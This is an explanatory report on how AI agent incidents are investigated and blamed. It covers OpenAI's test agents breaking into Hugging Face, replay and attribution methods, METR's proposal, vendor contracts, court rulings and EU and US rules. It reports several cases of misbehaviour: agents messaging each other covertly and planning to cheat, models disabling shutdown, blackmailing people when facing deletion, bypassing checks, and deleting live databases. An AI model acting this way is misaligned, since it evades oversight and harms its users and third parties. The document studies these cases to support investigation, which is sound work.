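The published findings give METR's reply some support. METR disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main motive, reported falsified entries in OpenAI's records, and disclosed that the first set of transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity. A team that just repeated its host's account would not have published these findings. But METR was not free to choose its questions, even though it could reach its own conclusions. Its report is good evidence about how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but very little about how well OpenAI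 supervised them.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, to validate key findings. OpenAI's report does not include CrowdStrike's findings, so outsiders cannot use them to fill the gaps in METR's.

### How OpenAI described its own fault

OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack and that its controls had failed to contain them, but it was more guarded about its own decisions. It called the models' actions unintended and attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It wrote of the missed warnings that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

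In that sentence, OpenAI concedes that it might have acted sooner but does not say that it should have. Grigorev, by comparison, blamed himself for losing his course database and named the precautions he had skipped. OpenAI does not say who decided on 27 June to let the test continue. It also does not say who approved the restart on 7 July or what they knew about the message board.

"Unexpected" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. OpenAI's own timeline shows agents leaving messages for one another from 12 May and reaching the internet through Artifactory from 26 May. By 27 June, its responders knew that agents in the same test were using Artifactory to communicate and as a way into the network, although an attack on Hugging Face on this scale may well have surprised the company.

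## Finding the cause once the sequence is known

OpenAI and METR largely agree on what the agents did to Hugging Face and in what order, but they give different reasons for it. Even when only one agent is involved, its actions can fail to show why it took them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes two hypothetical runs in which an agent investigating a database fault checks the same component. In one run, it is working through every layer of the system from the top, while in the other it is following up a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so investigators cannot tell the two runs apart from a timeline of those calls.

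The right repair depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a blog post about investigating why models misbehave, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was trying to speed up the program and misunderstood what the code did, a filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval may be enough. If it deleted the code to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter. The post calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm.

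The post also lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one test, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once researchers told them the shutdown instruction took priority. The post presents these cases to show that innocent explanations deserve checking, so the list can't be used to judge how often such explanations are right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote openly about their plans to cheat.

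### Why "the model erred" is seldom enough

Grigorev's agent erred in proposing `terraform destroy`, but the old state file and Grigorev's failure to stop the command were also causes. Investigators who conclude only that "the model erred" would be right about this case and many others, but the only fix they could recommend from that is a better model.

Tests of agents also suggest that an agent's surroundings can cause failures. Kirgis and colleagues collected results in which tool errors accounted for 50% or more of failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool improved performance by over 10%. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to deal with such problems first, because they can distort measurements of the model's ability. It also suggests replacing "Why did the agent fail?" with narrower questions that a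 log can answer. To check whether a tool was missing, for example, an investigator can search the log for the error "command not found".

### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for this search in August 2025. They borrowed from accident research in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash from a pilot's slip back to supervision and the airline's own practices. They divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

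- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the standing instructions and the harness.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool with too much access or a false web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term describes what an investigator can observe, and does not assume that a model thinks like a person.

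An incident can involve all three. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, and the system and the context help explain why the error occurred.

In an invented case, a travel company asks its agent to cancel the 25 test bookings left over from a software trial. The agent looks up how to recognise a test booking, searches the booking system and cancels 140 bookings, 115 of them real. The transcript and the booking system's audit log match at every step. Staff propose three explanations.

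| Factor | Explanation | What would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A week earlier, the agent's vendor had added an instruction to finish tasks without asking questions | The vendor's change log and transcripts of similar jobs | The agent had skipped such questions before the change too |
| Contextual | The staff wiki said that test bookings had references starting with T, but the Tenerife office now used T for real ones | The full model input and the wiki's edit history | The wiki page was not in the input |
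| Cognitive | The search results showed that customers had paid for 115 of the bookings, but the model overlooked this | The search results as the model received them, and the chain of thought | The harness had cut off the payment column |

The last row shows how easily investigators could blame the wrong part. If the harness cut off the payment column, the model never received it, and the fault lies in the system. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages.

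They also match each type of record to the causes it can help identify. Developers' documentation and change logs can help identify system factors, and information about the tools can help identify contextual ones. The model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three types of cause, although the stated reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. The travel company has its wiki and probably the transcript, but only the vendor has the change log, so if the company investigates alone, it is more likely to find fault with its wiki than with the vendor's instruction.

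The records could confirm all three explanations by showing that the instruction was in force, the wiki page was in the input and the payments were visible. The company still would not know how much each one mattered. Developers can face the same problem with their own systems. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

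### Comparing rates in replay

Investigators can use replay to test the explanations one at a time. The travel company uses a copy of its booking system, so that no more real customers lose bookings, and restores the copy to its state before the incident. It gives the agent the same request, model version, settings and documents, and runs the job many times. Then it runs the job the same number of times after removing only the vendor's new instruction. It counts a run as harmful if the agent cancels the copy of any real booking.

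One replay proves little because the model's output varies. If the agent goes wrong in 24% of runs, a single replay has a 76% chance of going well even with every cause in place. The company therefore needs to compare two rates. If *x*₁ of *n*₁ runs with the suspected factor are harmful, and *x*₂ of *n*₂ runs without it, then:

*p*₁ = *x*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *x*₂/*n*₂

difference = *p*₁ − *p*₂

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

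approximate 95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose the agent cancels real bookings in 12 of 50 runs with the instruction and in 2 of 50 without it. The rates are 0.24 and 0.04, so the difference is 0.20. The standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76/50 + 0.04 × 0.96/50), or about 0.066. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.13, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33.

The instruction therefore very probably makes the agent more dangerous in this task, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The formula is less accurate when a count is as small as 2, but Newcombe's method, which is more accurate with small counts, gives almost the same interval, 0.06 to 0.34. The company would need about four times as many runs to halve the width of the interval.

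Without the instruction, about 2 runs in 50 would still have been harmful, so the instruction was necessary for at least 10 of the 12 harmful runs that included it. If the replays match the original conditions, the real bookings would have had roughly a five in six chance or better of surviving without the instruction.

The company should then test the wiki page in the same way. Suppose only 1 run in 50 is harmful when it corrects the page but leaves the instruction in place. Correcting the page then lowers the rate of harmful runs from 24% to 2%, a drop of 22 percentage points, while removing the instruction lowers it by 20. The two drops add up to more than 24 points because most of the harmful runs depended on both the instruction and the error on the page, so investigators should not expect the causes' shares to add up to 100%.

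To test the cognitive explanation, the company could give the same input to a different model. If that model checks the payments and cancels only test bookings in all 50 runs, the original model's weakness contributed too. If the company tests 20 factors that make no difference, about one will produce a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance, so it should check any surprising result with a fresh set of runs.

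Researchers have explained behaviour in tests by removing a suspected cause and comparing the results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which models that faced deletion blackmailed people. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction was a major cause in this scenario, but the blackmail that continued without it must have had some other cause.

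Investigators can also vary a suspected factor by degrees. In another experiment described in the post, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic code check and then save a small file to the project. Existing errors in the code caused the check to block the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors, contrary to its instructions. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding the work of fixing them, and the rate did fall steadily as they reduced the number of errors.

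The researchers then tested whether the model would try to hide what it had done by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after using a workaround than after fixing the errors. They concluded that the model was avoiding effort, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that they could easily be wrong, for example if the model had recognised the test.

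### What breaks a replay

The developer may have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A newer model with a similar name is a poor substitute because the developer may have trained the behaviour out of it. Even with the original model, investigators need the settings that control randomness in its output and the version of the harness in use at the time.

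Documents and outside services may also have changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the transcript and copies of the file system. Investigators can then feed recorded tool results back to the agent, a method that *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* calls mock replay. The travel company could use this to compare two sets of instructions without accessing the live booking system. But recordings cover only the requests in the original run. If the replayed agent searches by date instead of by reference, it needs a result that nobody recorded. The post suggests having a language model invent a plausible one, though the test would then rely partly on invented results.

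If the harness did not save the full model input, investigators have to rebuild it and may leave out the sentence that caused the harm. Kirgis and colleagues note that the input can be hard to reconstruct because the model provider, the harness and the task each supply part of it. To test the wiki page's effect, the company also has to start the replay before the agent reads the page. If it removes the page but starts just before the cancellations, the input will still contain the agent's earlier reasoning, which already mentions references starting with T.

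Finally, the agent may notice that it is in a test. Dubois and colleagues describe AgentHarm, a set of safety tests in which error messages revealed a folder called "benchmark" to the model. An agent that notices such a clue may behave better or worse than it did in the incident. In some tests, Google's Gemini models recognised which forbidden action the researchers were looking for and took it on purpose. The travel company should therefore keep realistic names and dates in its copy, and check the chains of thought for remarks about testing.

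### Automatic failure attribution

A transcript may contain hundreds of steps, and investigators cannot replay every one, so researchers have tried using a language model to read the transcript of a failed run and identify the agent and step at fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores for this task. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the model identifies the right step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

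Suppose the travel company had divided the job between agents, and its search agent wrongly listed the Tenerife bookings at step 12. If a model correctly identifies the search agent but places the error at step 18, the company would know which agent to examine, but not which of that agent's inputs to change in a replay.

Zhang and colleagues created the first well-known benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), they compared three ways of using a model: giving it the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining transcript contained the error. Even the best models of the time did very badly at finding the step where the error occurred.

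The benchmark is still in use, and the results remain modest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several methods on its two parts, which cover agent systems that people designed by hand and systems that software generated. One of the methods in the comparison, Direct LLM Screening, got these scores:

| Type of agent system | Right agent | Right step |
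|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 53% | 19% |
| Generated by software | 42% | 29% |

The paper's own method, EMFA, models how an error spreads from one step to later ones, and it had the highest step accuracy in the comparison on both parts. But every method was much less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. A step accuracy of 19% is far better than random guessing, which would be right 2% of the time in a 50-step transcript, but an investigator relying on it would still start at the wrong step in about four cases out of five.

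The evidence is also narrow. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a test set, apparently the same one, of 184 failed runs by two agent systems using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It compares its approach with AgenTracer, a small model that other researchers trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked. Current agents may fail differently than the two tested, and a database deletion may look very different from a wrong answer to a test question.

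Researchers also disagree on how to define the right step. *A Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest error that causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation ends in failure. In the travel case, the first definition points to the misleading list at step 12. The second excludes that step if a later agent could still have noticed the payments, and might instead point to the first real cancellation, at step 30. A transcript contains only one continuation, so investigators would have to replay the run many times from successive steps to estimate when the harm became unavoidable.

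AgentRx, another method described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, produces output that is easier for investigators to check. A language model writes rules that a correct run should follow, AgentRx tests every step against them, and a second model judges the list of violations. For the travel company, one rule might be to cancel only bookings with no payment. A person could check both the rule and the violation at step 30 within minutes.

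These tools are therefore better for choosing which steps to replay than for deciding the cause. They can also accept claims too readily. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that METR's AI analysts at OpenAI had been "very credulous". Some causes are also not steps and would not appear in any transcript, such as the vendor changing the instructions a week earlier or training having rewarded the model for finishing quickly.

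### METR's proposal to trace causes into training

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate a model's tendencies after such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it in detail. METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

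Under the proposal, investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need new experiments to answer that last question, because they can't answer it from records of the incident.

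In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the scoring program doesn't detect cheating, training can strengthen that too. METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs strengthened cheating, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

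The proposal asks for much more access than a customer or a victim would have:

- running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- reading complete transcripts, or using the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interviewing staff
- using language models to search the training data for similar incidents and count them

For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data and observing how the resulting model behaves. This is the same comparison as the travel company's replay, but each run without the suspected factor requires training a model again. Counting similar incidents takes much less work but provides weaker evidence, because a model may have cheated often in training without being rewarded for it.

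METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final version of the model, the version outside testers have usually received. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal, but its argument supports METR's request for training records.

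A serious objection to full investigations is the time and skilled staff they require. METR acknowledges that one could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Hiring may be harder than raising money. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents at four companies by May. Investigating all of them in full would be unrealistic, so someone would have to choose which to investigate, and a company that chose for itself could leave out the most embarrassing cases.

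Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Training data and methods are trade secrets, and transcripts may contain customers' private information. Ezell and colleagues add that companies unsure of their legal liability may avoid documenting an incident in detail. METR usually compromises by letting the company remove non-public information from the report, as it did with OpenAI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an outside reviewer can still disagree with a company under these terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

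The company can also refuse access. METR has begun investigating Anthropic's incidents, but such access remains voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. To limit the burden, they would allow an investigation only after a clear trigger, confine it to the incident and put one agency in charge. The law would protect certain confidential information. The agency could demand training records but would need the same scarce researchers to interpret them.

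## How responsibility was assigned

Investigators can agree on what caused an incident and still disagree about who was at fault. Public accounts often treat three questions as one: what caused the harm, who should have prevented it, and who must pay for it or report it. When Grigorev lost his course database, the causes included an old state file and a command the agent had proposed. He concluded that he should have prevented the loss by reviewing the command. He also bore the cost, although nobody tested whether he was obliged to.

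Amazon both named a cause and assigned blame when it attributed the Kiro disruption to "user error".

### Who blamed whom

| Case | Who blamed whom | Who accepted fault | Public support | Who held the agent's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Lemkin blamed Replit and its agent | Replit; SaaStr took a small share | Statements and selected screenshots | Replit |
| Gemini CLI file loss | Gupta blamed the agent | The agent, in its reply | A purported record of the session | Gupta |
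| PocketOS deletion | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" | Railway, in part, for its design | The request, which both sides quote, but no log | PocketOS and Cursor |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | Grigorev blamed himself | Grigorev | His post-mortem | Grigorev |
| Kiro disruption | Amazon employees blamed Kiro and a lack of review; Amazon blamed access settings | Amazon, but only for "user error" | Statements | Amazon |
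| Medicare portal intrusion | Australia's prime minister blamed OpenAI for its late notice | OpenAI | Emails about the notice; statements about the intrusion | OpenAI |
| EchoLeak | Aim Security blamed Copilot's design | Microsoft, by rating the flaw critical | A repeatable attack | Microsoft |
| Copilot's missing file names | Korman blamed Microsoft | Microsoft repaired the fault without telling customers | A test that Microsoft reproduced | Microsoft |
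| Copilot and confidential emails | Microsoft blamed a code error | Microsoft | Its own alert to customers | Microsoft |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A US senator blamed OpenAI for letting its tests continue | OpenAI, for its controls but not for any particular decision | Matching records of the attack; statements about OpenAI's decisions | OpenAI |

The party with the logs wrote the accepted account in only some of these cases. OpenAI supplied most of what the public knows about the Medicare intrusion, and Gupta and Grigorev described what had happened on their own computers. But Replit held the logs of its agent's deletion, and most people know Lemkin's version. Korman wrote the standard account of the missing file names without access to Microsoft's internal records. Amazon could have released Kiro's records but relied on a statement, and the Financial Times' version still circulates.

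What stayed unknown depended largely on who controlled the logs, and in all three cases that was the company whose conduct was in question. Replit could show which command its agent ran, Amazon could show whether anyone approved the deletion, and OpenAI could show who let its tests continue after the alert of 27 June.

Companies admitted faults in their products more readily than bad decisions by their staff. Replit, Railway and Microsoft all repaired a design or code, but none said who had accepted the risk, and only Grigorev listed his own choices.

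The agents in all three database deletions ran on Anthropic's models, yet none of the three owners mainly blamed Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the models were not at fault, because the owners could see that Replit and Railway had lacked safeguards but not how Anthropic had trained its models.

These ten cases became public because a customer complained, a researcher published findings, or a company disclosed the incident. They would not include a case in which a vendor quietly compensated a customer who then said nothing.

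### What the contracts let a customer recover

The customer's contract usually determines in advance who bears a loss. The table compares three sets of business terms: Replit's *Commercial Agreement* (February 2026); Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers companies that use Cursor; and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). The row on backups also draws on a list of shared duties in Replit's documentation.

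| | Replit | Cursor | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | The platform will "perform materially in accordance with the Replit documentation" | The service will perform substantially as documented | Railway will not knowingly include harmful code |
| Backups | Replit's job, for databases it manages | Customer's job | Customer's job |
| Lost data | No specific rule | Cursor owes nothing | Railway owes nothing, including for recovery |
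| Lost profits | Replit owes nothing | Cursor owes nothing | Railway owes nothing |
| Most the vendor will pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Effect of gross negligence | None stated | Removes the cap only | Removes the cap and the exclusions |

All three companies make the customer responsible for supervising the agent or its access. Replit tells customers to approve sensitive actions themselves and to treat this step "as a real review, not a click-through". Railway makes the customer "responsible and liable for all uses" of the access it provides, which presumably includes an agent's use of a token it finds in a file. If customers let Cursor's agent run code without confirmation, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, holds them "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature".

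Other developers have similar terms. Anthropic's *commercial terms* require customers to decide where a person should review the model's output. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for what follows from a customer's "failure to review Output". *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion, Cursor added its warning that users bear the risks of AI suggestions.

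Suppose a company pays Cursor $6,000 a year and Railway $4,000, and the agent deletes the company's live database. Staff spend $25,000 worth of time rebuilding the data, and the company loses $60,000 in sales. Under these terms, it would probably recover nothing from either vendor, because both exclude liability for lost data and lost revenue. The cap of 12 months' fees would then be irrelevant.

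Proof of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, would let the company claim the whole $85,000 from Railway. It would also lift the cap on a claim against Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. But Anysphere also excludes data and revenue losses, with no exception for gross negligence, so a court would have to decide whether the law allows that exclusion. Evidence of what the vendor already knew would therefore be valuable. In the PocketOS case, a customer could cite the earlier forum post about the same operation, and Railway could respond that it had documented such deletions as permanent.

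A Replit customer has a better argument but faces the same low cap. Replit's documentation states that its agent cannot modify the production database. If the agent modified it anyway, the customer could argue that the platform had not performed as documented and that the cost of restoring the data was a direct loss. If Lemkin had paid only for his monthly plan and the charges he reported shortly before the deletion, the cap in the 2026 agreement would have limited his recovery to about $633.

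It is not publicly known which terms PocketOS had accepted. Smaller customers may recover even less, because Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to users without a business agreement, cap liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A summary of Railway's *Terms of Service* lists arbitration, a ban on class actions and caps on damages, but gives no figures for the caps.

The approval record can determine who bears the loss under such terms. A Cursor customer who switched on automatic execution accepted the risk. If the setting was off and the agent ran a command without asking, the customer could claim that the service hadn't worked as documented. An investigator should therefore save the settings and approval prompts early, before anyone cancels the account. Anysphere deletes the customer's data after a 30-day download period following cancellation. The customer has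 one year to bring a claim under US federal law, or two years under state law.

### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

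Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation with Air Canada's chatbot. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided the case without knowing why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. A customer may therefore win by proving only what the agent did. But the ruling comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle whether Air Canada could have recovered the money from a supplier.

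Later US rulings, all made before any trial, extend the question to the companies that make the software:

- In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against a company whose software screened job applicants. She accepted that employers may have made Workday their agent in the legal sense, meaning someone with authority to act for another, by delegating hiring decisions to it.
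- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app after her son's suicide.
- In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to win its case against the maker of a shopping agent. Users had given the agent permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. An appeals court suspended her order during the appeal.

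The Amazon ruling applies most directly to agents with borrowed access. If it stands, an agent could do what its user wanted and still break the law on the system it entered.

No court appears to have decided who pays when an agent destroys its own user's data. Crane had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit by PocketOS seems to be public. Cases may be scarce because the contracts limit claims to at most a year's fees, which would rarely cover a lawyer's bill. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They accuse it of violating consumer-protection law, so the case is unlikely to settle who pays for a company's lost database.

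### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit this liability.

The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, subject to protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

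Another presumption helps claimants who have the records but cannot interpret them. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, if an agent deleted a family's photographs and its developer refused a court order to hand over the transcript, the court would presume that the agent was defective unless the developer proved otherwise. A company whose customer list was deleted could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses it privately too, so a freelancer who kept one address book for friends and clients could not claim for losing it.

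The directive would therefore not have helped PocketOS, DataTalks.Club or Lemkin's company, even if they had been in the EU after the start date. They would have had to rely on their contracts or national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, and the deployer to keep the logs they control for six months. After a postponement in 2026, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

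Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. But an agent that writes code or manages bookings is not normally high-risk, so these rules would probably not have required a report on any of the three database deletions.

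Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It is unclear how far it covers the Hugging Face intrusion, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

A deployer may already have to report an incident under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. Accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, and the organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company like PocketOS could therefore have to report before anyone knew whether the agent, the token or the hosting company was at fault.

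### The US inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the subpoenas cover the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

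The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers. The agency could compare OpenAI's promises about its safeguards with OpenAI's own records. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency plans to subpoena third parties later, which could give it evidence that neither company controls.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion with a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, demanded documents by 1 October, and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless". The Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that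 the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley cited METR's assessment when he wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own report, which describes the alert of 27 June, is better evidence for his claim. It does not establish what the company's leaders knew, so Hawley would learn most from the unpublished alert tickets and staff messages.

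OpenAI has been slow to release records to Congress. House members asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, but OpenAI provided only some of them, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine doubts that the Senate inquiry will lead to regulation. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the dates are specific enough that the House members could dispute them if they were wrong. By mid-October, neither the FTC nor Hawley appeared to have published any findings.

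### Deployers or developers?

One argument for holding deployers responsible is that they know which database is live, can restrict the agent's permissions and can test their backups. Anthropic could not have known that a PocketOS token that gave control over live data was in an unrelated file. Restricting permissions and testing backups are often cheap, as Grigorev's repairs showed. A deployer would also have less reason to take these precautions if it expected the developer to pay for every loss.

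Only developers can examine how training shaped a model's behaviour and change it. Companies that build the surrounding product have similar power over its defaults. When Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, it protected every customer, including those who had never heard of PocketOS. Relying on every customer to discover the same gap would be wasteful and probably impossible.

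The contracts also ask a lot of deployers. Companies buy agents to save people work, and a customer who reads every command before it runs loses much of that benefit. Vendors can fairly reply that customers choose when to switch off the prompts. But customers can make an informed choice only if they know how often the agent goes wrong, and the vendor has far more evidence about that than any one customer.

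Neither argument supports leaving an outsider to pay. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not given OpenAI's agents permission or agreed to any terms about reviewing their output. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in those cases, so it could not blame a customer. When the developer and deployer are different companies, the deployer is often easier for the outsider to identify. Holding the deployer responsible first, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, means the outsider doesn't have to investigate the supply chain. But if the deployer then can't recover more than a year's fees from its vendor, it also pays for faults that only the vendor could have fixed.

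A fairer rule for business losses would assign responsibility according to who controlled the evidence as well as who controlled the agent's access. The deployer would be responsible for the permissions it gave and the approvals it skipped, and the vendor for defaults and behaviour that the deployer could not change. If either side failed to produce a log that it controlled and should have kept, a court would presume the disputed point against it, much as the Product Liability Directive does for consumers. Replit would then have had a reason to publish its command log, and PocketOS would have had to show where its agent found the volume's identifier. A court can restrict who reads the logs if vendors object that they contain trade secrets or other customers' data.
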